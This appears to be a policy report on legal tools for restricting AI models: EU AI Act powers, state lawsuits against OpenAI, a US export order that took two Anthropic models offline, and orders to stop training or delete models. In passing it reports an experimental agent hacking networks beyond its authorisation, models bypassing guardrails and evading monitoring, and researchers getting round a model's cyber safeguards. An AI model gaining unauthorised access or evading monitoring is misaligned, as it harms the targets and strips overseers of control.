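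The omnibus also added a ban in response to the Grok case. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This covers systems made for that purpose and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures against it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second part matters more for a general chatbot such as Grok, which has many lawful uses. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Vergnolle wonders whether the EU would do better to enforce its existing rules before adding new ones. But the new ban does fill a gap, because it applies to the AI's supplier even if no large social network spreads the images.

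Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the power that comes closest to targeting frontier models directly. It lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task and that other companies can build into their products. The AI Office can first demand documents and evaluate the model, and it may open talks in which the developer offers binding commitments. Although the Act calls the measure a "request", the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

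An order under Article 93 of the EU AI Act to withdraw a model could make it unavailable to every business that uses it in the EU, and the developer would lose customers in 27 countries at once. This would do far more commercial damage than any ban on a chatbot service so far. Investors would have reason to take the threat seriously if the Commission seemed likely to issue such an order.

The power applies only to supplying a model in the EU, so a developer could keep training its next model in the United States and selling the current one there. A recall also would not remove downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The Commission can instead ask for measures to reduce a serious risk without withdrawing the model, and developers will probably prefer to agree to those, as they did with the Garante and the Korean regulator.

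### An emergency order that widened access

Regulators can also use interim powers to make chatbots easier to reach. Meta, which owns WhatsApp and has its own AI assistant, had banned rival assistants from the messaging service and later let them back for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' free access within five working days (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). The Commission acted under competition law, before finishing its investigation, to prevent "serious and irreparable damage to competition".

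Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified keeping them out, and that the fees gave them meaningful access. The order can last up to three years while the investigation continues, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

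The legal reasoning in the WhatsApp case is close to the case for suspending a chatbot, because in both a regulator argues that waiting for a final decision would allow serious harm. But the harm in the WhatsApp case was that people had less choice of chatbots. An effective order saves rival developers money and gives them access to WhatsApp's users, which makes building assistants a slightly better investment. Some campaigners want the Commission to use its emergency powers against AI companies, but it also uses them to help AI companies compete.

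## American state lawsuits and the Florida case against OpenAI

Unlike the European Commission, regulators in American states generally cannot suspend a chatbot during an investigation. A state attorney general, who enforces state law, can demand records from a company or negotiate with it, but normally needs a judge's order to make it change what it does. Attorneys general have mostly sued chatbot companies under old, general laws, so they have not had to wait for new laws about AI.

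### Suing without a chatbot law

Every state has a consumer-protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices, much like the federal law that the FTC enforces. Under these laws, the attorney general argues that something the company told its customers was misleading and asks for penalties and an order to stop. Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, early in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called it the first state action against an AI chatbot and reported that some companies had already begun changing their practices to prepare for investigations.

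A *public nuisance* claim is broader. The state argues that the defendant is unreasonably endangering something the public shares, such as health or safety, and asks the judge to make the defendant remove the danger. States have used such claims against tobacco and opioid companies, with mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product. A chatbot company could make the same argument.

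Lawsuits take years, so a state that wants quick results asks for a temporary injunction. The judge has to decide before hearing all the evidence, and the test is demanding. The Minnesota Attorney General (2026) set out the federal courts' version in a July 2026 court filing. The judge considers how likely the requesting party is to win the case, whether it faces irreparable harm, how that harm compares with the harm the order would do to others, and the public interest. The requesting party has to prove its case on all four.

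Florida's courts apply a similar test, but they have sometimes made it easier for governments enforcing their own laws by presuming irreparable harm. Anyone who obtains a temporary injunction must normally post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. Those losses could be enormous if the order delayed a frontier model, but a judge can excuse the state from posting a bond.

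### Florida's June lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in the circuit court of Highlands County. The 83-page complaint has ten counts. Four are under the state's consumer-protection law, and the others allege negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. The state wants damages, the surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as reported in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

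Florida mainly argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was not. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, then cites a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports the state's gravest allegations, which are that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide.

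Figures in the complaint also suggest that the penalties might matter little to OpenAI. The state believes tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT, and it puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion. If a judge counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, or about 0.02% of the company's value. Counting each conversation as a violation could produce a far larger sum. Even so, an order to change the product or halt a model would probably cost OpenAI more than any likely fine.

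OpenAI first moved the case to federal court on the grounds that the complaint mentioned the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires parental consent before companies collect data from children under 13. Florida replied on 10 July that it was suing only under state law and had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) explains. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), published by Mealey's on 10 September, reports that the federal judge sent the case back. By then, more than three months had passed since Florida sued.

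### From the chatbot to the models

In those months the attorneys general began to look at OpenAI's internal conduct as well as its products. On 3 August the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states (2026), including Florida, wrote to Altman about an experimental model that had gained unauthorized access to several computer networks. They asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could control them, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The letter was not binding, but eight weeks later Florida asked a court for something much stronger.

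Uthmeier filed the motion for a temporary injunction on 28 September. Besides the limits on new models and on minors, he wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, and to stop the chatbot from using first-person language and prolonging conversations to keep people engaged (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

OpenAI could satisfy most of these demands without delaying a model.

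| Florida's demand | Could OpenAI comply in Florida alone? | Likely effect on new models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep minors off ChatGPT | Yes, with location and age checks | None |
| Collect no data from under-13s without parental consent | Yes, with the same checks | Slightly less training data |
| Stop misrepresenting safety and accuracy | Partly, since its website and advertisements reach every state | None |
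| Make ChatGPT less human-like and stop prolonging conversations | Yes, largely by changing its standing instructions | Little |
| Develop no new models without independently approved safeguards | No, since users everywhere share the same models | Delay until approval |

To meet the first four demands, OpenAI could choose among the options Scribner describes, which are to create a Florida version, withdraw from Florida or change the service for everyone. A Florida version would leave the service unchanged elsewhere, but OpenAI would have to maintain a separate version and locate users reliably. Withdrawal would give up what the complaint describes as millions of users. A national change is simplest to run and becomes more attractive as more states make similar demands. OpenAI has already tailored its service for one territory, introducing stronger age checks in Italy alone in 2023.

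### The incidents behind the motion

To justify the limit on new models, Florida cites several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Stan lists a breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. Florida also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, such as models bypassing guardrails or trying to avoid monitoring.

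These incidents are good evidence that OpenAI could not fully control its agents, but weaker evidence for an urgent order in a Florida consumer case. Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, and none of the targets Stan names was a Florida consumer. Florida can still bring a deception claim, arguing that the incidents prove OpenAI's safety statements false, or a nuisance claim, arguing that uncontrolled agents endanger everyone. The deception claim is closer to settled law, but its natural remedy is for OpenAI to stop making the false statements. The nuisance claim would better justify a halt to development, but a court is more likely to reject it as new.

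Florida's cleverest argument uses OpenAI's own words. Altman had publicly supported slowing down, and Florida argues in its motion that he and OpenAI "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". That should make it harder for OpenAI to call a slowdown ruinous or absurd. But a company can favour limits that also bind its competitors and still oppose an order that binds it alone. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made this point in reply, telling Axios that the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". He also said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

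Because the lawsuit targets one company, it may do little to slow AI overall. Customers and researchers could move to Anthropic, Google or Meta.

Florida can cite OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models as proof that a halt is feasible. OpenAI can reply that a court order is not urgent because the company has already stopped the training. However, nothing obliges OpenAI to continue the pause.

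By early December, more than two months after Florida filed the motion, there appears to have been no public report of a ruling or hearing, so the restrictions the state requested had apparently not taken effect.

### Could a Florida judge stop work in California?

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so Florida relies on its "long-arm" statute to sue the company in Highlands County. The statute gives state courts power over outsiders who do business in Florida. That power is fairly secure for claims about how ChatGPT affects Floridians, because the service has many users in the state.

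An order about training would reach much further. In principle, a judge with power over a company can forbid it to do something anywhere, because the order is addressed to the company. If OpenAI defied such an order in California, the Florida court could fine it for contempt. Courts in other states might not help enforce the order, since the constitutional duty to respect other states' judgments generally applies to final judgments, and a temporary injunction is not final.

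In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars a state from punishing a company in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. If the state where OpenAI trains a model does not require an outside party to approve the safeguards first, OpenAI could argue that Florida is trying to do this.

Florida's best precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small spaces, even though almost all the farms were in other states. The ban applied to sales in California, and farmers who did not sell there could ignore it. By analogy, Florida might be able to stop OpenAI from offering a model to Floridians because of how the company built it. However, voters passed the California ban, and a judge would be taking a bolder step by creating a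 similar rule under a general consumer statute.

A ban on supplying unapproved models in Florida would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on training them, and it would fit the complaint, which asks the court to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida". But OpenAI could comply by geo-blocking Florida. It could still train an unapproved model and sell it in the other 49 states, leaving Floridians with an older one. OpenAI could also appeal immediately against a temporary injunction of either kind.

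### Nine more states

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Texas sued nine days later, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). That brought the number of states suing OpenAI to ten, eight of which had signed the August letter.

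Most of the allegations resemble Florida's. The eight states say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users depend on it by flattering them and imitating emotion. They also accuse the company of creating a false impression of safety with its former non-profit status and an unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research.

Some of these cases also concern AI development. Iowa included a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the eight states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that they are aligned with human values. There is no accepted way to show this, so such a condition could amount to an indefinite ban if a judge took it literally.

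The more likely result is a settlement. Bernard and Hendrix see the suits as a follow-up to the states' case against Meta over teenagers and social media, which ended in a settlement in August. Zweifel-Keegan likewise argues in *A view from DC* that attorneys general are reusing their social media methods against AI developers. A similar settlement with OpenAI would probably involve money, age checks and changes to how ChatGPT talks to teenagers. OpenAI could agree to all of that and keep building models. It would also have good reason to make the changes nationwide, because following ten sets of state rules would be expensive.

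### Partial bans by use and age

State legislatures have passed narrower laws that ban certain uses of AI but leave chatbots available. Scribner gives two examples from mental health. Illinois bars AI from providing treatment or making therapeutic decisions on its own, though it allows limited administrative and supplementary uses. Nevada prohibits AI systems from posing as mental-health providers.

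These laws are hardest on small companies that sell only the forbidden use. The AI therapy app Ash stopped serving people in Illinois in 2025, and its maker complained to them that the state's law had left general-purpose chatbots alone. People in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT about depression, so the law may have moved some users from a specialised product to a general one, the opposite of what someone trying to slow frontier AI would want.

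Some local institutions set their own rules for AI. New York City's schools ban certain tools for students and limit some uses of generative AI in high schools. One Florida court district lets lawyers use generative AI but requires them to disclose it in certain filings.

Age limits could matter more commercially because they remove a whole group of customers, whom companies would rather keep on a restricted version. In August 2026, after Florida sued but before it asked for the injunction, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate service for minors. The service gives OpenAI an argument against excluding minors altogether. When the eight states sued, Pusateri cited the company's parental controls and age-specific protections.

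### What lawsuits did to Character.AI

Character.AI is a better test of what lawsuits can do, because its maker is far smaller than OpenAI and depends on companion chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of the app's characters. Other families sued later. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product.

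Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s the following month. It cited news reports and questions from regulators and did not mention the lawsuits, though they very likely played a part. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, but Kentucky sued the company the same month.

Character.AI probably lost its youngest users because of litigation, but they made up less than a tenth of its users, according to its chief executive. The litigation came too late to explain why the company stopped competing to build the best models. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google hired both founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's technology. Character.AI said then that it would rely more on other companies' models. The founders went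 back to working on AI at Google, a much richer developer.

### The free speech limit

Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment, which limits government restrictions on speech, protects a chatbot's answers. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat Character.AI's output as speech. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, saying ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has raised the same First Amendment defence, but she has told a federal court that it does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

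Users also have rights, including the right to receive information. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge, Harold Kahn, ordered OpenAI to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked for about three weeks. The man's former girlfriend said he had used the chatbot to harass her and would use it to plan threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, still objected to the order and asked whether a court could cut off someone's Gmail account in the same way. The man was not a party to the case, so he could not defend his own right to speak. The same objection would be much stronger against an order that barred every minor in Florida from using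 ChatGPT.

Uthmeier lost one such argument in August 2025, when a federal judge refused his request for a temporary injunction against Snapchat. The judge found that the Florida law behind the request, which keeps children off certain social media, was likely unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). But in November 2025 a federal appeals court let Florida enforce the law while litigation continued. The OpenAI case also rests on general laws against deception and nuisance rather than a law about who may speak online, so the company has less obvious grounds for a constitutional challenge.

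A company can also sue first, as xAI did in 2026 when it challenged a Minnesota law against AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people. xAI asked a federal judge to block the law temporarily, so it had to meet the four-part test. In its filing of 31 July, Minnesota told the judge that such an order is "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right". The dispute had reached a federal appeals court by October. If xAI can raise a substantial free speech challenge to this law, where the harm is unusually clear, states should expect more difficulty defending restrictions on ordinary conversation.

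A ban on training raises a different problem, because a model in training is not yet producing text for the public. A judge might regard training as industrial activity that the state can regulate for safety, or as a necessary step towards publishing speech. No court appears to have decided the question for a frontier model.

### Federal law and the Federal Trade Commission

Federal law can override, or *preempt*, state law. The federal judge who returned Florida's case to state court rejected only complete preemption, a rare doctrine under which federal law takes over a subject so fully that a state claim becomes a federal one. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims. For instance, COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with it, which might defeat the part of Florida's case about children's data but would not affect the claims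 about safety or nuisance.

The federal executive has also opposed state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. General consumer-protection and nuisance laws are harder to challenge because they apply to every business. But a court order that used them to control how a company trains its models would look much more like AI regulation and would invite a challenge.

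FTC orders apply nationwide, so a company can't comply with one by changing its product only in Florida. While the agency pursues a case, it can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, and Congress gave it an easier test than private parties face. The judge weighs the FTC's chance of success against the effects of an order, and the agency does not have to prove irreparable harm.

The FTC's power to impose penalties is more limited. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, though it can seek penalties under COPPA. Once a company is under an FTC order, each further violation can cost it more than $50,000. Companies often settle, and the resulting orders commonly last for 20 years.

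The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. It can use what it learns to bring a case or negotiate a settlement, or it can close the investigation. It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, which suggests that any order would cover what the companies promise consumers and how they handle data. To halt the development of a model, the FTC would have to show that the development itself was likely to injure consumers, a difficulty that also weakened the 2023 complaint asking it to stop GPT. The federal government can take a model offline faster with export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026.

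## The American export order that took two Anthropic models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo, and shut off both models for everybody. The department lifted the controls 18 days later. No privacy or communications regulator had acted against a chatbot so fast or over so wide an area, so the case is a good test of how a forceful ban affects development.

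### Why it was unclear that the law applied

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad. They cover weapons, civilian products with military uses, and the technology behind both, such as designs and source code. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on most civilian items. The rules can also apply within the country. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, called a *deemed export*.

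BIS can avoid the usual public rulemaking by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular exports as soon as it arrives. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

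The main legal question was whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the clearest candidate for controlled technology, but users receive only the model's replies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill was still pending in June, and Congress would have little need for it if BIS already had that power.

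Commerce had two possible answers. One is that foreign developers can ask a model a huge number of questions and train their own models on the replies, a process called distillation, so access eventually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained. The deemed-export rule does not cover the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

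In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the other answer more promising: some of a model's replies are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information someone would need for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those replies, but to justify blocking every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which the two sides disputed.

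The letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It did not explain why that rule required a licence for users in Britain or Canada. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government's authority was plausible. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called that authority novel and uncertain.

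### From the launch to the return

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered a model of this class too disruptive for general release, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out.

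Within days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Accounts of what followed differ. David Sacks, the White House's former head of AI policy, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of their concern.

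The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. It disabled both models for Americans as well, although the order did not require that. It left its older models running.

Senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend. Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained an improved filter against the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts the filter's success rate at over 99%, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to trusted partners and exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports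 that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious weaknesses quickly, and to provide computing power for joint research. It did not promise to make its models smaller or develop them more slowly. The outcome resembled the conditional bans in Italy and Southeast Asia, except that Commerce never published its conditions.

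### How it compares with other orders

| | Italy's order against ChatGPT (2023) | Asian blocks on Grok (2026) | US export order (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | In force on receipt, with 20 days to report on compliance | Two formal notices from Malaysia in the eight days before its block | Informal request, by Sacks's account, then under ninety minutes |
| Reasons | Public within a day | Public statements | Confidential letter, which Bloomberg published four days later |
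| Court review | Available, but OpenAI did not contest the order | Philippine regulator apparently acted without going to court first | A customer sued, but no ruling before the controls ended |
| Territory | Italy | Each country's own territory | Foreigners worldwide, and in practice everyone |
| Who could lift it | The Garante, on published conditions | National authorities, after promises from the company | The Commerce Department, with no published criteria |

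The order had worldwide effect largely because Anthropic is an American company, and American authorities can easily enforce the law against its staff and servers. Italy could not have taken OpenAI's models offline worldwide.

The department also faced fewer checks. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a Californian startup with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. No court appears to have decided whether they were lawful, so the next company to receive such a letter will have little legal guidance.

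Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in reviewing ordinary licence applications.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whether he had bypassed required consultation and public notice. In the same letter, they asked what would get the order lifted and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of the four, Ted Lieu, later co-sponsored a bill that would require frontier developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models in an emergency, according to his office. The bill would not settle when the government may order a shutdown.

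### Was the order justified?

Supporters of the order mainly cited the danger and the need to act quickly. Sacks described the bypass as a way to get a working cyber weapon out of Fable 5, and if he was right, a regulator could not have spent months on hearings while the model stayed online. Kessler said the order followed the government's own assessment of the risks. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis thought the concern might well be legitimate and saw no deliberate attempt to cut off Europe or other allies.

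Anthropic had also helped make the case for intervention. It had publicised the dangers of Mythos. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models two days before the order. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous ones.

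The evidence for this order was weaker. Anthropic tested older and less capable models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's AI testers agreed that the safeguards had been extremely strong even before the new filter. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that writes secure code. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that one of them, Chris Wysopal, said the shutdown also hurt the defenders who used the models to find flaws in their own systems.

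No developer knows how to prevent every such bypass, so Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But the government reportedly had no plans to apply it to other companies' models with similar abilities, which made some observers suspect a political motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order.

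Some critics supported government oversight in principle. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that the White House had ignored the voluntary review scheme it chose only ten days earlier. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) blamed the lack of any standard process or proportionate remedy. The power to withdraw a dangerous model within hours is easier to defend than this use of it, because weaker models with the same capability stayed online.

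### Lost access and lost business

There is no public figure for the revenue Anthropic lost. Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, though some had to change software that called Fable 5 directly. TechSpot reported that Legion said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. As a plaintiff, Legion had reason to emphasise its losses, and the model had been available for only three days.

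Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow growth by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to complaints about how long the company kept Fable users' data, disappointing Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI and perhaps the season. He does not mention the June order. The quarter began on the day Fable 5 returned, so any sales lost during the shutdown would have reduced the previous quarter's revenue. Customers who left for good could still have lowered third-quarter revenue, but nobody has published a count of them.

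The damage to trust abroad is just as hard to measure. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might move to models from their own countries, though he thought Europe had no real alternative. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) drew a similar lesson for India. If other governments respond by funding their own frontier models, the order could eventually increase spending on AI.

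Investor confidence recovered quickly. On a crypto exchange where people bet on Anthropic's future share price, the price fell about 4% within minutes of the news and rose above its earlier level within about a week, according to Oninvest. These contracts are not shares, and by the time the price recovered, traders had heard that a deal was close. The forecasting firm FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value was about $627 billion during the ban and $720 billion after it, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. When Anthropic filed to go public in October, it still warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

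### Releases and training

The order may have changed how other companies release models. Linthicum predicted a "chilling effect" that would make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model. On 26 June another developer announced that it would first give its new models to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and release them more widely in the coming weeks. Mayer Brown, which reports the announcement, does not link it to fear of a similar order. The White House's voluntary scheme, which lets the government see models up to 30 days before release, already encouraged such arrangements. But it became harder to refuse after June. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme.

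A staged release delays income and public access by weeks but doesn't stop the developer from training its next model. The Commerce order did not forbid training either. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, speculated that people who fear advanced AI might welcome the order because it could slow development. It was most likely to do so by restricting Anthropic's staff. For two weeks the order barred the company's foreign employees from its best models, and Rozenshtein warned that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. If such a rule were permanent, American developers would find it very hard to employ foreign researchers, which could slow them far more than losing subscriptions would. Commerce removed the restriction on foreign employees for Mythos 5 before it allowed public access again.

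Anthropic also moved some effort from products to the dispute, and its promises to the government will use staff and computing power that could have gone into new models. But a delay in its releases is hard to find. Anthropic's *Newsroom* listed a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, alongside the announcement of Fable 5's return. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, twelve weeks after the models they replaced launched, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). They might have come sooner without the order, but Anthropic has not said so.

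## Orders against training and orders to delete models

A company under a service ban can usually keep its models and train their successors, as Anthropic could in June 2026. It has fewer ways around an order that covers the model itself. If it must destroy the model, it has to use an older one until it trains a replacement, which for a frontier model takes months and a great deal of computing power.

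A *data-use order* forbids a company from training models on certain data, such as the posts of one country's users. A *model deletion order* requires a company to delete a model already trained on unlawful data. Legislators have also proposed laws that would ban developing systems above a certain level of ability, even if the training data is lawful.

### Orders to stop training on certain data

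Several authorities have tried to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. At the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused training on European users' posts in June 2024. During the pause, it kept training on other data, including public posts by users elsewhere, and released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

That month Meta announced it would start using the European posts on 27 May. The Irish regulator let the plan go ahead after Meta improved its notices and its objection form. A German consumer group, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, then asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May, so training could begin as planned. After a quick examination, it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and that no less intrusive method would work as well. It also noted that users could object or make their posts private.

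The Cologne ruling still allowed a full lawsuit later, but winning one might do little for people whose posts had already been used to train a model.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, went further than the Irish regulator's request and issued a binding order. On 2 July 2024 it suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy that allowed AI training on users' data, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for non-compliance. Meta also temporarily switched off some generative AI features in Brazil. The ANPD lifted the suspension after 59 days, once Meta had agreed to notify users, make it easier to object and leave out the data of under-18s. Meta could then train on Brazilian adults' posts.

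The Irish regulator's August 2024 case against X was the most forceful of these actions, and the first time the regulator used its power to ask the High Court for an urgent order. Two days later, X promised to suspend training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and it made the promise permanent in September. But the promise covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and X did not have to destroy any version of Grok. xAI released Grok-2 five days after the first promise. In April 2025, the regulator opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

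None of these actions appears to have stopped a company from developing its next model. Meta and X had plenty of text besides one region's posts. An order against using certain data would slow a developer much more if the data were hard to replace, like the web pages that supplied most of OpenAI's early training data.

### Orders to destroy a model

The Irish regulator also asked the European Data Protection Board what should happen to a model that a company had trained on unlawfully processed personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the Board said that authorities could order the company to erase the data or, in some circumstances, the model. No European authority appears to have given such an order for a frontier model.

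A month later, South Korea's PIPC ordered the destruction of a much simpler model. The payment service Kakao Pay had sent customers' data to Alipay, a Chinese-owned payment company, which used it to build a scoring model for Apple that estimated whether a customer would have enough money to pay for App Store purchases. According to the PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay first sent Alipay data on about 16 million users to build the model. It then sent data every day from June 2019 to May 2024, covering some 40 million people in all. The data included Android users, although the scores were for Apple's store.

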